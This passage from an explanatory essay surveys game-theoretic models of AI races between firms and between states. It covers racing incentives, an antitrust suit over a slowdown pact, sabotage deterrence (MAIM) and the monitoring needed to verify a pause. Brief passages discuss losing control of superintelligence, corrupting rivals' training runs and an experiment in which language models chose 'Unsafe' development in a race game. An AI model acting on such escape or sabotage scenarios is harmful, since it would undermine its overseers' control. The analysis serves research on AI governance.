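The test is worth 10.5 units, about a tenth of everything the world has without the launch. Economists call this an option value. If the test is wrong one time in five, it is still worth about 5 units, and a planner should accept any delay that loses less than that. Waiting without the test would gain nothing here.

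### Giving the bad outcomes extra weight

Ambiguity isn't the only reason to depart from expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may care about how good and bad outcomes are spread across a gamble, even with known probabilities. In her risk-weighted theory, an agent starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a function of its probability. For two outcomes,

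$$u_{\text{worst}}+f(q)\,\bigl(u_{\text{best}}-u_{\text{worst}}\bigr),$$

where $q$ is the probability of the better one. If $f(q)=q$, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use $f(q)=q^2$. With an 18.3 percent risk, $q$ is 0.817 and its square is 0.667, so launching is worth 86.8 and the agent holds back. The highest acceptable risk falls from 23 to 12 percent.

This caution is separate from the curvature of utility, which lowers the value of extra wealth. It can also lead somewhere unexpected. Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, has argued that a risk-averse rule combined with longtermist values can favour making human extinction more likely. The reason is that extinction may not be the worst outcome. Say that humanity's survival has a 95 percent chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 5 percent chance of leading to one full of suffering, worth −1,000. Expected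 utility gives survival a value of 45, better than the zero of extinction. With $f(q)=q^2$, its value is

$$-1000+0.95^2\times1100\approx-7,$$

so extinction ranks higher. Most people would take this as a reason to reject one of the premises. It also shows that "be more cautious" is incomplete advice until someone says which outcome is the worst.

### Tiny chances of vast value

Expected utility has the opposite problem when there is no limit on how good an outcome can be. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing a future with $10^{16}$ additional lives. Its expected benefit is 10,000 lives, so expected utility ranks it above a programme certain to save 1,000 people. A large enough possible benefit can outweigh every ordinary good cause, however weak the evidence for it. Philosophers call a willingness to accept such trades fanaticism.

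One remedy is to put a ceiling on utility, as Jones's formula does for wealth when $\gamma$ is above 1. Adding more lives to a good outcome then eventually makes no difference. The drawback is that near the ceiling, the planner barely cares whether a good future contains a billion people or a trillion. Another remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. But a planner could then split a 1 percent danger into a million separate dangers of one in a hundred million each, and ignore them all.

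The case for reducing AI risk doesn't have to depend on fanaticism. The survey medians are percentages, not trillionths, and Shulman and Thornley reached their conclusion by counting only people alive today. A single donor or researcher may have a tiny effect on the total risk, but so does one person on road safety. The worry is strongest when the case for a project needs both a tiny probability and an astronomical number of future lives, because any error in the probability is then multiplied by that number.

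## Why would companies race towards a disaster that they all fear?

A company that slows down alone may just give a rival the lead and leave the danger much as it was. Economists have built several models of this problem, and their results differ on some practical points, such as whether it helps for companies to know how much progress their rivals have made.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first formal models of an AI race. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest score $c-s$ finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability $1-s$ and otherwise works.

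A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI works, $1-e$ if a rival's AI works and 0 after a disaster, where $e$ is the level of enmity. At $e=1$, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, so a large $\mu$ means capability matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more than letting a rival win, so the gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is $\varepsilon/n$. The two are equal at

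$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}.$$

More teams and more enmity both lead to fewer precautions. The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. For $\mu=2$, the model's formulas give:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, $e=1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, $e=1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, $e=0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
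| 5 teams, $e=0.5$ | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowing each other's capabilities raises the danger because teams can then tell when cutting corners is worthwhile. If the best team leads the second by $\Delta$ and chooses safety level $s$, the second team can win only by lowering its own safety level to $s-\Delta$, which is also its probability of avoiding disaster. Winning is then worth $s-\Delta$ to the second team, whereas letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$, where $e$ measures how much a team minds its rival winning. Overtaking is the better choice whenever $s$ is above $\Delta/e$, so the leader keeps its safety level no higher than $\Delta/e$, which is close to zero when the rival is close behind.

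Extra teams make things safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability. The weak teams then take the risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. At $\mu=6$ and $e=0.5$, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 percent.

### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

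Above a critical market size, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there. The firms race anyway, because a catastrophe would harm them whether or not they took part. Suppose that a working AGI is worth 100 to its builder, a catastrophe costs every firm 300, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. Building AGI is then worth

$$0.7\times100-0.3\times300=-20.$$

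A firm with no rivals would not build AGI. But if a rival is going to build it regardless, staying out is worth −90, while racing with an even chance of winning is worth 35 − 90 = −55. So if each firm expects the other to race, both race and get −55. If both stayed out, each would get 0 and neither would want to start racing, but one firm can't bring that about alone. Tan's *The Suicide Region* studies the same puzzle in the rivalry between the United States and China.

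Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources can lower the risk because developers can spend more on both safety and speed, but in a more crowded market they raise it. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in one market and increase it in another. To predict which, a regulator would need to know how likely the firms themselves think a disaster is.

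In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A government project that put safety first could also lead private firms to be more careful. A firm that convincingly committed to moving slowly could have the same effect, since its rivals would slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita added that a company can ask for regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that also binds its rivals eases the pressure on it.

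### How far do two rivals go before they stop?

Firms in these models can't watch a rival slow down and then respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, two firms observe each other and decide at every moment whether to continue. Each firm's technology advances at a steady speed until the firm stops for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The leading firm's progress creates the danger, which is a transition risk.

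A little more progress raises a firm's future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. A firm whose rival has stopped therefore continues until that percentage has fallen to the probability of losing them all.

Under this rule, the capability frontier advances at least as far as it would under a monopolist, meaning a firm whose rival never got started. In the model, a stronger rival never reduces the percentage gain from advancing, so the last active firm has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist has.

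The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and kept believing, wrongly, that the rival was about to stop. Once the firms reach that point, either can end the race by stopping, because the other will see this, have no reason to continue and stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh's example of firms competing for market share shows how far apart these points can be. When the firms are level, progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 80 percent a year. The hazard starts at 20 percent a year and grows at 40 percent a year. Their formulas give:

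| Who decides | Stops after | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| The two firms jointly | 1.0 years | 22% |
| A monopolist (lower limit) | 1.9 years | 44% |
| Two level rivals (upper limit) | 3.5 years | 78% |

With perfect observation, the race ends, but much too late. In the computed equilibrium for this degree of rivalry, both firms go to the upper limit. Near the end, each firm's progress mostly takes profits from the other, so both would earn more if they stopped earlier together.

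### Slow news and low trust

Now suppose that a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until the rival finds out, a firm that stops first falls behind and still faces the danger from its rival's work. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and it becomes an equilibrium for both to race until disaster.

In the numerical example for this case, the hazard is so high that both firms would stop at once if they could see each other. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium only when firms take more than 15 years, on average, to learn that a rival has stopped. AI companies would surely notice sooner than that, so this delay is a weak explanation for racing here. Shorter delays cause a milder problem, in which each firm holds out for a while, hoping the other will stop first.

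Distrust does more damage. Suppose that each firm might be of a type that never stops, whatever its rival does. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on the probability that each firm gives to the other being willing to stop:

- Below about 9 percent, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria.
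- Above about 17 percent, the chance that two willing firms race forever falls quickly as trust rises. At 50 percent trust, it is at most 4.4 percent.

As detection gets faster, the outcome can get worse before it gets better. At a trust level of 8 percent, for example, the firms can still agree to stop at once if the average delay is three years. With a delay of one year, each is tempted to continue until it has seen the other stop, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a delay of six months, the other firm notices soon enough for a firm to benefit from stopping first, so it is again possible for the race to end.

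Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model it usually helps. The two results concern different kinds of information. A company has a reason to cut corners if it learns that a rival is close behind, but a reason to stop if it learns that the rival has stopped.

These results also depend on the danger ending when the firms stop. If existing systems remain dangerous, a higher level of risk can prolong the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have little future profit to protect.

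### Keeping pace with safety

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study that harder case and also let firms slow down, pause and start again. The model has three main parts:

- **Capability** is the total of a firm's past development. A firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) at every moment.
- **The safety threshold** is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a fixed speed $g$, which is between 0 and 1.
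- **The hazard** is zero while the capability frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a state risk, which may grow with the distance.

One unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate $\alpha$, and one unit of its rival's lowers them at a rate $\beta$. Start with both firms exactly at the threshold, and let the hazard above it be a constant $\lambda$. If both firms pace, they advance at speed $g$, face no danger and see their profits grow at $g(\alpha-\beta)$. If both race, profits grow faster, at $\alpha-\beta$, but disaster may end them. With a discount rate $r$, a firm's expected profits, measured in years of current profit, are

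$$\text{pacing: }\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)},\qquad \text{racing: }\frac{1}{r+\lambda-(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

Pacing is at least as good when

$$\lambda\ge(1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

If the hazard grows with distance, the same condition applies to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the growing hazard.

With $\alpha=0.3$, $\beta=0.1$ and $g=0.5$, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent a year. Below that, a firm can always do better than joint pacing by racing, so pacing can't last. A second cutoff, $(1-g)\alpha$, is 15 percent. At a discount rate of 25 percent, the outcomes are:

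| Hazard | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6.7 | 7.7 | Racing |
| 12% | 6.7 | 5.9 | Racing and pacing |
| 18% | 6.7 | 4.3 | Pacing |

The middle row shows how firms can race towards a disaster that they would both rather avoid. If the leader slows to the speed of safety while its rival keeps racing, the leader loses its lead and gives up profit growth of 15 percent a year to escape a hazard of 12 percent, so slowing down is not worthwhile. If the rival slows down too, it stops eroding the leader's profits, which restores 5 points of the leader's growth. The leader then gives up only 10 percent to escape the 12 percent hazard. Whether slowing down is worthwhile therefore depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

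Safety research helps in this model by reducing what a company gives up by holding back. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, one cutoff falls from 10 to 4 percent and the other from 15 to 6 percent. But when the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capability possibly can.

Delay makes cooperation harder because, once capabilities are above the threshold, firms have to pause and remain exposed to the danger until safety catches up. With a hazard of 12 percent, two evenly matched firms will do this only if the wait is shorter than about seven months. In this example, seven months of racing from the threshold is enough to create a gap that takes that long to close. After that, both firms prefer to keep racing, although they would have paced their development if they had started in time.

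### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between when a firm builds a capability and when its rival sees it deployed. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead before its rival can react. A longer lag allows a larger lead, which makes racing secretly more tempting.

With the numbers above and a hazard of 12 percent, pacing survives a lag of up to about three years. The limit falls to 17 months at 11 percent and eight months at 10.5 percent. Secrecy therefore matters most when the firms only slightly prefer pacing. Above the 15 percent cutoff, joint pacing can survive any lag.

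Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the effective lag by working inside the companies and reporting on their unreleased AI systems. The case for this may be stronger than their model implies, because the model assumes that a system creates no danger until its developer deploys it. A company that fears losing control of a system faces that danger before deployment.

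### Putting people and language models in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Each player faced one opponent and chose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average.

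Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in each round. Against a rival who chose Safe, it earned 2.4 points instead of 1, and against a rival who chose Unsafe, it earned 2 instead of 0.6. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie, but then risked losing everything. That risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

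In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, they can expect only 6.8. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against an always-Safe rival takes the whole prize and can expect about 99. Each player is therefore tempted to choose Unsafe, even though both do well if neither does.

People often chose Unsafe at every level of risk. The registered test found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent versions, and players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices. The rival's last move did predict them. In an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than 80 percent higher after the rival had chosen it.

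The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. The result was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The researchers also examined these questions only after their main hypotheses had failed.

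Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, with 60 sequences of play from each. These are the average shares of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds for most of the players:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
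| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

Behaviour can differ even when averages are similar. People's choices covered almost the whole range from always Safe to always Unsafe, while most of the models stayed within a narrow range. The rival's last move best predicted the choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5, but GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the players.

Adding competitors had no consistent effect. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 percent of its decisions when leading and 33 percent when last. Giving it a one-sentence persona with a high tolerance for risk changed its behaviour more than its position in the race did. With that persona, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent).

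It is also unclear how well the models understood the game, since a model that can't follow the race may still make moves that look like a strategy. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly recalled the rules 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time.

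In both experiments, only the winner could suffer the setback, and the loser kept its earnings. The results are evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, but neither experiment tested how people would act if one player's gamble could ruin both.

### What the models leave out

Fudenberg and Koh's firms know the hazard and can see the safety threshold. Real developers disagree about both, which could be enough to start a race. Suppose one firm thinks the hazard is 8 percent and the other thinks 18 percent. In the example above, the first firm prefers joint racing and the second prefers joint pacing, although they have the same profits and discount rate. Better evidence about the danger might promote cooperation as much as better monitoring would.

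The modelled firms also care only about profits. Executives who worry about their families or the public have more reason to hold back, and Fudenberg and Koh note that counting harm to these people would make pacing easier. An executive who believes that a rival would handle AGI badly has a reason to race that doesn't depend on money. Armstrong and colleagues capture some of this with enmity, but the later models don't.

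Fudenberg and Koh's two papers each model only two firms. Cooperation between two leaders could fail if a third developer caught up while they paced themselves, and customers or investors might leave a company that slowed down. The safety threshold in both papers rises at a fixed speed, so firms can't choose to spend more on safety, which is the central choice in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. None of the models discussed here includes both that choice and firms that watch and respond to one another over time.

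### Is it legal to slow down together?

If pacing and racing are both equilibria, firms may need to talk to reach the better one, but competition law makes that risky. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind expressed agreement the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California on behalf of subscribers across the country.

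Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs see the exchange as an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They also point to a July statement in which senior staff at several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to companies replacing individual responsibility with a joint decision.

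That distinction creates a difficulty in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm doesn't benefit from slowing down alone but firms do benefit from slowing down together. But the firms in the model don't need a contract to do this. Each holds back because it sees the other doing so and expects a race if it speeds up. US antitrust law generally targets agreements between competitors, and similar behaviour alone is not enough to prove one. The legal risk comes mainly from the conversations firms would need to have to trust each other.

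The companies disagree about how much legal protection they need. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety discussions. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies didn't have to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for an exemption or for regulation.

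## Could rival states agree to slow down?

Companies can ask a government to hold them all to the same limit, but the United States and China have no higher authority to ask. Each will therefore keep an agreement only if it expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Whether keeping it is better depends on which game-theoretic model fits their situation.

Suppose two states can each either race or pause. Winning the race to superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, losing it is worth 20, and a joint pause is worth 60 to each. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If one or both states race, there is a probability $p$ of a disaster, which is worth 0 to both.

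| What the two states do | Value to the first state | If $p$ is 10% | If $p$ is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | $60$ | 60 | 60 |
| It races, the rival pauses | $100(1-p)$ | 90 | 50 |
| It pauses, the rival races | $20(1-p)$ | 18 | 10 |
| Both race | $60(1-p)$ | 54 | 30 |

A state always does better to race if its rival races. If its rival pauses, racing is better only if $100(1-p)>60$, which means that $p$ is below 40 percent. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and both states race although both would prefer the joint pause. If $p$ is above 40 percent, the game is a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to pause if the other does.

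A trust dilemma can still end in a race. A state should pause only if it thinks the rival will pause with a probability of at least

$$\frac{2(1-p)}{3p}.$$

The required confidence in the rival is 81 percent when $p$ is 45 percent, 67 percent when $p$ is 50, and 29 percent when $p$ is 70. A state therefore needs to be nearly certain of its rival when $p$ is just above the cutoff, but needs only weak assurance when $p$ is far above it. $p$ also has to be above the cutoff for both states, so disagreement about the risk can start a race between states, as it can between firms.

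The blogger Ikaxas, in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a general formula for the cutoff. Let $G$ be the gain from winning and $L$ the loss from disaster, both relative to a joint pause. The game changes at $p=G/(G+L)$, which here is 40/(40 + 60), or 40 percent. The payoff from losing the race does not affect the cutoff. If governments valued a disaster at −300 instead of 0, the cutoff would fall to 10 percent. Much of the disagreement about the game is therefore about how bad governments would consider a disaster to be.

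### The case for a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence: that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational enough to know this. The paper argues that these beliefs, if true, make racing a bad idea.

A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack first, perhaps with a limited strike on data centres and chip factories. A state can avoid that danger only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or believe they can win. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its developer, and it would be hardest to control after the sudden jump in ability that would make it decisive. Finally, the few people in charge of a successful project would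 have the same advantage over their own country. That makes a coup more likely, so an American victory could end the democracy that the project was meant to protect.

Loss of control, war and the collapse of its own constitution all reduce what a state can expect to gain from racing. A government that puts the chance of loss of control at only 10 percent could still prefer a joint pause once it adds the other two dangers.

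In one illustrative game, two states each get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. But the payoffs are assumptions, and the threshold is this low mainly because joint restraint is assumed to be worth much more than racing alone.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case with the opposite result. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it builds. The way to avoid this is an agreement that makes China less likely to build superintelligence.

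### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for unequal states and for luck. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe with probability 15 percent, while a state that pauses makes its system completely safe but slows down. Four variables determine the result:

- The **capability gap** is the leader's head start.
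- The **winner's advantage** $W$ runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The **cost of uncontrolled superintelligence** $C$ is a multiple of the value of a safe win.
- **Technological uncertainty** $\sigma$ measures how weakly a lead determines who wins.

Let $P$ be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let $s=0.85$ be the probability that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. The state answers a pause with a pause if

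$$C\ge\frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-P)\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)-1.$$

A similar formula gives the cost at which it would pause even against a rival that races. For two equal states, the formulas give these values of $C$:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| $W=1$, $\sigma=0.1$ | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| $W=1$, $\sigma=0.2$ | 0.8 | 2.2 |
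| $W=0.7$, $\sigma=0.1$ | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both states race when $C$ is below the first threshold, face a trust dilemma when it is between the two thresholds, and pause without needing any assurance when it is above the second. More uncertainty and a smaller prize both favour restraint.

Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, but the laggard races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. With $W=1$, $\sigma=0.1$ and a leader that would win an equal contest 88 percent of the time, subversion occurs when $C$ is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

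A cutoff of 1.6 is low. A government that thinks losing control would be twice as bad as victory would be good exceeds it. But the result depends on the 15 percent risk estimate, which Roussel and colleagues inferred from surveys about somewhat different outcomes. At a risk of 5 percent, the cutoff rises to 2.9.

The model's "pause" is also closer to careful development than to a ban. A state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins 18 percent of the time in the first row of the table, and if both pause, one of them eventually builds a safe superintelligence. A state that stopped work entirely would be more exposed to a rival that kept racing.

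Roussel and colleagues believe the perceived cost is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. Most of this is American opinion and diplomatic statements, which are weak evidence of how much power either government would give up.

### The case for racing anyway

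Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, thinks an arms control agreement would be unstable as AI approached superintelligence. Governments that understood the danger would also understand that a few months' delay could leave them permanently behind. Each would fear a "breakout", in which a rival suddenly dashes for the lead, and so would have a reason to go first.

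The same essay responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence is a misleading comparison. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but Ash writes of AGI that "Making it and “firing” it are the same action." Ash says a state that discovers a rival's finished system has no chance to retaliate, and concludes that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 percent.

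Ash's 50 percent figure is right only if disaster is no worse than victory is good. The point about retaliation still holds, because even a state in a trust dilemma needs to detect cheating early enough to respond.

Sarah Kreps goes further, arguing in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. Whichever game the two governments are playing, they are not behaving as they would in a cooperative equilibrium. The historian Niall Ferguson wrote in June 2026 that there was little sign of an AI arms control agreement between them.

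### RAND's models of the United States and China

RAND, where mathematicians devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, has published two game-theoretic studies of the race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost $c$. A careful country beats an accelerating one with probability $x$, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

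$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c,$$

and otherwise careful development by both is also an equilibrium. With $A=100$ and $B=20$, the cutoff for $c$ is 40 if a careful country always loses to an accelerating one. If it still wins 30 percent of the time, the cutoff is 16. Reducing the advantage of haste can therefore do as much for cooperation as a greater fear of disaster.

In another version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives and ends the game. If AGI is unlikely to come soon and both countries do better in the meantime when both are cautious than when both race, each can deter the other from racing by threatening to race in every round afterwards. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds are left to carry it out. This fits Aschenbrenner's worry about the period just before superintelligence.

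In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that cooperation between the United States and China would produce the most economic growth, but that in a single round the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds cumulative dangers that both countries share, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

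Repeating the game can sustain restraint in one study but adds to instability in the other. In both, a large enough shared danger can change the structure of the game.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The threat of sabotage might also deter states from racing for AI dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance, its rivals disable the project. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. Because each state expects this response, it doesn't make such a bid.

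In the opening example, with a disaster risk of 10 percent, racing alone is worth 90 and a joint pause 60. If sabotage returned the racer to 60, the racer would lose nothing by trying. Suppose instead that successful sabotage leaves the racer with 40, because of wasted investment and damaged relations. The threat of sabotage then deters racing only if sabotage would work more than 60 percent of the time.

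*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting frontier AI development, doubts that the threat meets this kind of test. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, and expects the process to take months. MIRI replies that it could move too fast for anyone to respond, or so gradually that no single step justifies an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that states would find it harder to see each other's progress than the proposal assumes. The proposal's designers hope that the threat of attack would persuade rivals to accept inspections. But, as MIRI points out, a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspections to detect.

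A project might survive sabotage even if a rival detects it, because developers can restore a damaged model from saved copies and spread computing hardware over many sites. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In simulation exercises that MIRI describes, the two countries often sabotage each other and both continue, but more slowly. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that the threat of sabotage is not credible, because neither country has the means to carry it out short of nuclear weapons.

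If sabotage can only delay a rival's project, a state would have to threaten wider punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. That threat raises the risk of the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea by arguing that no superpower would accept a rival turning an AI lead into permanent dominance. They say the impulse to sabotage will exist anyway, so the task is to make it stabilising. Root's model gives some support to the claim that the impulse will exist. It doesn't support the claim that the impulse can be made stabilising, because sabotage in the model actually happens and harms both countries, rather than remaining an unused threat.

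MIRI suggests drawing the line earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can see. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and reassurance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on becoming resilient to whatever happens, rather than try to win the race or restrict it.

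### Can either side catch a cheat in time?

Arms control is rare partly because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be manageable for superintelligence because a project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can spot, and would be separate from most civilian AI. They concede that this could change if developers learned to train such a system on smaller or scattered clusters.

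In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) examines the time available for a response when one country leads another by six months. The follower gets about 81 percent of its progress from copying the leader's methods and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, copying yields less as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

If both countries pause, their models stay the same, but they keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project therefore runs faster the later it starts. The follower would need 8.6 months to catch up if it began cheating one year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it began after two years. By then, the leader would have lost more than half its time to react, even though the visible gap hadn't changed.

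Gan puts this into a game with invented payoffs. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating without being caught in time 3.2, and an open race 1.0. A cheat caught in time ends up in the open race. If $q$ is the chance of that, cheating doesn't pay when

$$3.2(1-q)+1.0q\le2.5,$$

so a 32 percent chance is enough. To keep it at 32 percent as the window shrinks, the countries have to pay for more and more monitoring:

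| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of cooperating after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Neither country will pay for cooperation once it is worth less than the open race, which happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last at least 31.8 months, but if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research, and checking that they do, extends the agreement from 18.9 months to 25.5. If the rival were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost.

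Deterrence here means only that countries have no incentive to cheat. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma in which one country cheating brings a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If that risk were above 34 percent and the payoffs stayed the same, a country would do worse by cheating than by cooperating, even if nobody noticed. The countries would then be in a trust dilemma, and monitoring would only have to reassure them that the others are cooperating.

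### How much a pause would reduce the risk

Gan also simulates the danger. The results depend on the takeoff period, which is the time from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months at full speed in the baseline and 36 months in a slower case.

| | Catastrophe risk, 18-month takeoff | Catastrophe risk, 36-month takeoff |
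|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
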